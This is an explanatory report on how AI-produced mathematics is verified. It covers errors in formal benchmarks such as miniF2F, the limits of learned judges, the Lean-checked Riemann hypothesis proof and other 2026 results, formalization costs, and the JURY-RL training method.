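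### Errors in miniF2F and other benchmarks

MiniF2F has 488 problems, each in English and in Lean. Ospanov and colleagues found that the two versions differed for more than half of them. They corrected over 300 formal statements, including 16 that were unprovable as written, one of them because of a missing pair of parentheses. Other formal statements were easier than the competition problems because they included a helpful assumption or gave away the answer.

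In one experiment, a model from the Kimina project translated each English problem into Lean, and Goedel-Prover-V2 tried to prove the result. On the original test set, this system scored 77.5% when every accepted proof counted, but 49.2% when Ospanov and colleagues gave no credit for oversimplified problems. On a corrected version of the set that still included the answers, the two scores were 74.2% and 69.7%.

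Scores on miniF2F, such as BFS-Prover's 72.95%, may therefore overstate how many of the original competition problems a system can solve. Comparisons of the same prover with and without a critic are more reliable, because both versions are tested on the same statements.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, and a program proved that something was wrong in 398 of those cases. Half of the 398 came from assumptions added without proof in ProverBench, one of the five benchmarks. Another 79 were counterexamples showing that a statement was false. The versions overlap, so the totals count some problems several times and are not error rates.

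Faulty statements can lower scores as well as raise them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 problems with proven faults. Neither solved any, because the statements were unprovable. After corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Repairing statements in ProofNet that were too weak lowered the provers' scores. A benchmark with both kinds of fault could produce a plausible overall score even if many of the individual results were wrong.

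### Who decides what a statement means

Developers often use a language model to judge whether a formal statement matches the original. Ospanov and colleagues compared one such judge, which uses back-translation, with people on miniF2F's original test set. The two translation models, Herald and Kimina, had either one or up to 128 attempts at each problem.

| Translator | Attempts | Approved by the judge | Faithful according to people |
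|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Herald | 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| Kimina | 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |

With one attempt, the judge was too strict and must have rejected many faithful translations. With 128 attempts, it approved almost everything, but the translations were only slightly more faithful. This is the usual danger of using a fallible verifier to select from many attempts. After 128 attempts, people considered 37.3% of Herald's translations unfaithful. The judge rejected only 2.5% of all the translations, so it must have approved at least 93% of the unfaithful ones.

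A model can instead flag possible errors for people to judge. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 92 problems with known labels, asking GPT-5.2 about six kinds of error in each. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Such a model could help experts decide where to look first, but they would spend most of their time on false alarms.

Newer models can find subtler problems. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a geometry paper, used an agent based on GPT-6 Astra to attack its formalization for several hours. The agent found two false claims among the results taken from the literature. One was a faithful formalization of an error in the original source, and the other did not match its source. This is a good example of what a model can find, but a single audit does not show how many errors the model missed.

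Unfaithful statements may be especially common when a model formalizes ordinary solutions without supervision. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examined 314 statements that a system had proved in Lean and estimated that only about 43% were faithful to the problem. For a problem with the answer 129, one statement was merely that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129, which is true regardless of the problem. The estimate is rough because one person checked 45 examples.

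Some projects therefore keep people in charge of the statements. *M2F* (2026), a system that formalizes textbooks, uses models to sort statements for review, but people approve those used to test provers. They do so because a model wrote the statements, and the models reviewing them may share its mistakes. The auditors found nothing to correct, but they did not record how many statements they checked.

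*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool that compares a paper with its formalization. A program checks whether each formal proof is complete, and a language model separately judges whether the formal statement matches the paper. The model does not see the result of the proof check, so a complete proof cannot bias its judgment.

Kernel bugs are much easier to deal with than unfaithful statements. Gopinathan's short proof of a contradiction let anyone reproduce the Collatz bug, and one correction fixed it for everyone who updated Lean. The developers can keep such a proof as a permanent test, and users can recheck old proofs with the corrected kernel to find any that depended on the bug.

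Correcting the CombiBench statement fixed only that statement. People can forget to exclude zero in other statements too, and automatic checks will catch only some of these mistakes. Corrections may not reach everyone who uses a benchmark. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that several versions of miniF2F are in circulation and that papers often do not specify the version.

Checking that a formal statement matches the original is easier to share for famous problems. Many people can examine one formal version of the Riemann hypothesis, for instance, and comparator can then test any number of proposed proofs against it. In the discussion that Rute started, the mathematician Timothy Chow contrasts this with an ordinary lemma in a new paper. He says an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that the Lean version means the same thing, even if the author is honest and helpful.

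## How new mathematics is checked in practice

The best-known AI-assisted theorems of 2026 came with Lean proofs. Outside experts confirmed within about a day that the code for the largest, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, proves the intended statement. Ordinary results get far less attention. Many new papers have no formal proof, and some come with Lean code that does not contain their main theorem.

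### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line in the complex plane. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and the hypothesis limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. He published a four-page note and the Lean code, but no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*).

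The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They applied four tests from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London.

| Test | How people carried it out |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the theorem? | They used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
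| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the proved theorem with a separate file that states the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib |
| Is the formal proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

The first test was unusually easy to pass because nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit Alpöge's argument. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported it in a journal 16 months earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*.

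Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his checks on the day of the release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. His copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, which rules out an altered definition hidden in the library. The independent kernel nanoda checked the complete proof in 28 minutes. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company that helped produce the proof, so it matters that many other people compiled the code too.

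Reading the argument could not have replaced these checks. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The communities' certificate concerns the ordinary Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge also proved the generalized hypothesis, the same claim for a wider family of functions. Sutherland's comparison confirmed that all five main theorems in the code match a file of statements. A person still has to check that each statement in that file means what it should.

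### Navier–Stokes, matrix multiplication and Cohen–Lenstra

The Navier–Stokes equations describe fluid flow. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that their solutions can "blow up", reaching infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that OpenAI fully formalized its results. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had announced three related results with Lean proofs. He held back a fourth because its Lean check had not finished. The blog describes this use of Lean as a time-stamp, since it lets authors establish a result before they can write a readable explanation.

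OpenAI also published a written proof, but the Lean check does not cover it. Torres, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in October that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem stands, because Lean accepted a proof of it. But a mathematician who uses a lemma from the written version elsewhere cannot rely on the Lean check unless the lemma also appears in the code.

The matrix multiplication result also had a different kind of check. OpenAI proved that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations and no fewer. It published the faster method in October, and outside researchers then wrote their own proofs of it. In November, OpenAI added the proof that no method can do better and formalized the exponent in Lean, as Maier recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The outside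 proofs are valuable because they do not depend on OpenAI's formal statement, but they cover only the faster method.

In December, Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of number theory predictions about the statistics of class groups. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that computers checked the main theorems. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the AI agents as they searched for the proof.

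### Papers whose main theorem nobody formalized

OpenAI's October release contained 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Someone who heard that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume, wrongly, that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

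OpenAI has retracted three of the about 400 papers without Lean code because of a sign error. Whatever review these papers had before release missed it. The retractions amount to less than 1% of the papers without code, but the share with errors could be higher, because only mistakes that somebody noticed are counted, and few people may have read most of the papers closely.

Watching mathematicians work cannot reveal the wrong proofs that everyone has accepted. To estimate how many there are, someone could formalize a random sample of accepted papers. If all 100 papers in a sample were correct, the share of wrong ones among accepted papers would probably be below 3%. The sample would have to be random because authors may be more willing to formalize proofs they already trust.

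### What formal checking costs

Formalization used to be too slow for most working mathematicians. Bernstein (2025), in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, quotes a 2008 estimate that formalizing one textbook page took a week, or $150 in outsourced wages. The formal proof of the odd-order theorem, a result about finite groups, had 15 authors and more than 150,000 lines, while the original proof had 255 pages.

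Bernstein's own experience was better. Formalizing the proofs in four of his papers took a few weeks per paper, compared with about a year for the rest of the work on all four. He estimated that formalizing two other papers would take a few months each, because the proof assistants' libraries lacked the necessary background.

Language models have since taken over much of the writing of formal proofs. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, reports that two of his joint research papers were formalized in Lean within a month of a colleague's suggestion in February 2026. More than a dozen people in the same field have now done this with their own papers, and Taylor says the process has become much easier since. The cost can also be low. Josef Urban's *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* reports formalizing textbook topology with tools that cost $100 to $200 a month.

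A few weeks is therefore a cautious estimate for an ordinary research paper in a field that the library covers well. The remaining human work is mostly confirming the definitions and statements. Taylor thinks ten hours of Lean classes is enough preparation for this, at least for one's own papers, but nobody has measured how many faulty statements a reader with that training would miss.

Checking very large proofs also takes powerful computers. An Anthropic model formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in September, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026). When Buzzard tried to compile the 13 million lines of code, his machine ran out of memory. He could vouch for the proof only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

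### Where the library runs out

Mathlib has over two million lines and covers most undergraduate mathematics, much of what graduate students learn and some research topics. Outside these areas, a project must define its objects before it can state a theorem about them. *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, by Min, He and colleagues, argues that researchers should therefore formalize whole theories instead of isolated statements.

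The definitions needed for a formal statement can be long. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully.

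Buzzard says the best evidence that the definitions are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. This is good evidence against some mistakes. If a wrong definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and Lean should accept no proof of it. But a definition that let too many groups onto the list would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove, so a successful proof would not expose the mistake.

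Faster formalization may add many more definitions that nobody has read. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort but oppose formalizing everything as quickly as possible, because they think that would probably do lasting damage.

Some reasoning has no agreed formal statement. Lean can confirm that the Navier–Stokes equations allow infinite speeds, but not that the equations are a good model of water under those conditions, or that a research plan is sensible. Even a human reviewer has little to check without the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research, mostly in computing, and found that 83% had released their code but only 38% had released these seeds or logs.

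### The case for learned verifiers

A learned verifier can read a written argument even if no one has formalized the subject. It is most useful for finding errors, because a person can inspect the step it flags. Approval is harder to use, since it identifies no step to inspect and the verifier may have missed an error.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours after posting it that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. This shows how quickly models can help people find possible errors in a text that would take years to formalize by the older methods, but not how often the reported problems are real.

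In their own reports on DeepSeekMath-V2 and MaxProof, DeepSeek and MiniMax say that learned verifiers can guide the writing of competition proofs. Research proofs are a harder test because competition graders have a marking scheme and a known solution, while a new theorem may have only a handful of qualified readers.

The evidence is even weaker when a model judges its own work on questions without a formal answer. Ding and colleagues cite ChemCrow, a chemistry system from 2023, whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell its correct results from its flawed ones. Newer models are much better, but the example shows why a system's approval of its own work needs an outside test.

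### JURY-RL

Formal checking and learned judgment can also work together in training. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, trained models on 7,500 competition problems without using the known answers. The model's own votes propose an answer, and a Lean proof decides whether it earns a reward:

1. The model writes eight solutions to a problem, and the most common final answer becomes the candidate.
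2. A second model translates the problem and the candidate answer into a Lean statement, in up to eight versions.
3. A third model compares these versions with the original and selects one that it considers faithful.
4. A fourth model makes up to 16 attempts to prove the statement, and Lean checks them.
5. If Lean accepts a proof, every solution with the candidate answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

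Step 3 is a learned verifier, and its mistakes can let wrong answers through. Suppose the problem is to find the smallest x for which x² = 3x, and the model's candidate is 3. A careless translation might include only the equation 3² = 3 × 3. Lean would correctly accept a proof of this equation, and the model would be rewarded for a wrong answer, since the smallest x is 0.

Chen and colleagues measured how often this kind of failure goes undetected. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers their Lean pipeline accepted were correct, compared with 75.9% for a language model acting as judge. The pipeline accepted 88.0% of correct answers and the judge 96.1%. If both checked the same answers, these figures imply that the pipeline's false-acceptance rate was about half the judge's. The pipeline's rate was still far from zero, although the kernel may have made no mistakes. Among translations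 of 500 MATH problems, about 12% of those the learned checker approved were unfaithful.

### When Lean finds no proof

A candidate answer may be correct even if the prover finds no proof, because the translation may have failed or the prover may have been too weak. Giving all eight solutions a reward of 0 would teach the model nothing, because training depends on differences in reward within the group. Rewarding the most common answer without a proof would reinforce common mistakes.

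Chen and colleagues instead use a fallback that they call ResZero. Let m be the share of solutions that give the most common answer. Each of those solutions receives

−c × m × (1 − m),

where c is 0.01. Each of the remaining solutions receives

m × (z − average z) + c × m²,

where z is the share of the other remaining solutions that agree with it. The rewards always add up to zero. Suppose four solutions answer A, three answer B and one answers C, and Lean finds no proof of A. The last column shows the rewards after training divides them by the group's standard deviation.

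| Answer | Solutions | Reward for each | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −0.0025 | −0.02 |
| B | 3 | +0.086 | +0.84 |
| C | 1 | −0.248 | −2.42 |

The fallback avoids rewarding A, but it strongly favours B, which Lean has not checked. If seven solutions give A and one gives B, the scaled rewards are −0.38 for each of the seven and +2.65 for the one. So if Lean fails to prove a correct answer that nearly every solution gives, training pushes the model towards a wrong answer. This should be fairly uncommon, since the pipeline accepts 88% of correct answers.

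### Results of JURY-RL

The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general abilities.

| Source of the reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Known answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Language model as judge | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
| Lean proof, or 0 if none | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
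| Lean proof, or majority vote if none | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| Lean proof, or ResZero if none (JURY-RL) | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |

JURY-RL did about as well as training with the known answers and beat the judge on all three models, by 1.0 to 2.3 points. But the table also shows a 7.2-point gap on Qwen2.5-7B between a plain majority vote and JURY-RL with a majority vote as the fallback. By the paper's formulas, these two give the same reward, because the most common answer earns it whether or not Lean finds a proof. Chance or some other difference between the runs must therefore explain that gap, and could also explain part of JURY-RL's lead.

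A training step with 128 problems took about 100 seconds without outside checking. The Lean pipeline initially added about 200 seconds and the judge about 80. The added time shrank as training went on, because the model often repeated answers whose verdicts the system had stored.

Coverage is a more serious limit. The translating model produced valid Lean code for 97% of miniF2F problems but only 67% of those from a 2025 competition. JURY-RL also has the usual weakness of outcome rewards, because Lean proves the answer separately from the solution that the model wrote.

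### Correct proofs and understood proofs

Mathematicians disagree about how much a correct proof is worth if nobody understands it. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) cares most about the consistency and reliability of mathematics, which formal checking directly supports. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and learn from. By their definition, 17 million lines of Lean would not be a proof, even though they establish that the theorem is true.

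On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge also announced proofs of blowup without an outside force for the Navier–Stokes equations and, with a third author, for the related Euler equations. According to Torres, Terence Tao ranked that day's results by how well people could digest them. He put the Euler proof first because it is readable. The written Navier–Stokes proof is readable but incomplete, and the Riemann proof exists only in Lean.

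Experts can sometimes work through an AI proof after it is produced. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that they have done so for the AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks authors to show that they understand their papers. Its program committee said it adopted the experimental rules for 2027 because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. The video is required even if the paper has a Lean proof, and a clear explanation does not establish that the proof is correct. Authors may submit at most five papers, which appear publicly under their names.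 The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions, and in November 2026 the public list for 2027 had 1,665.
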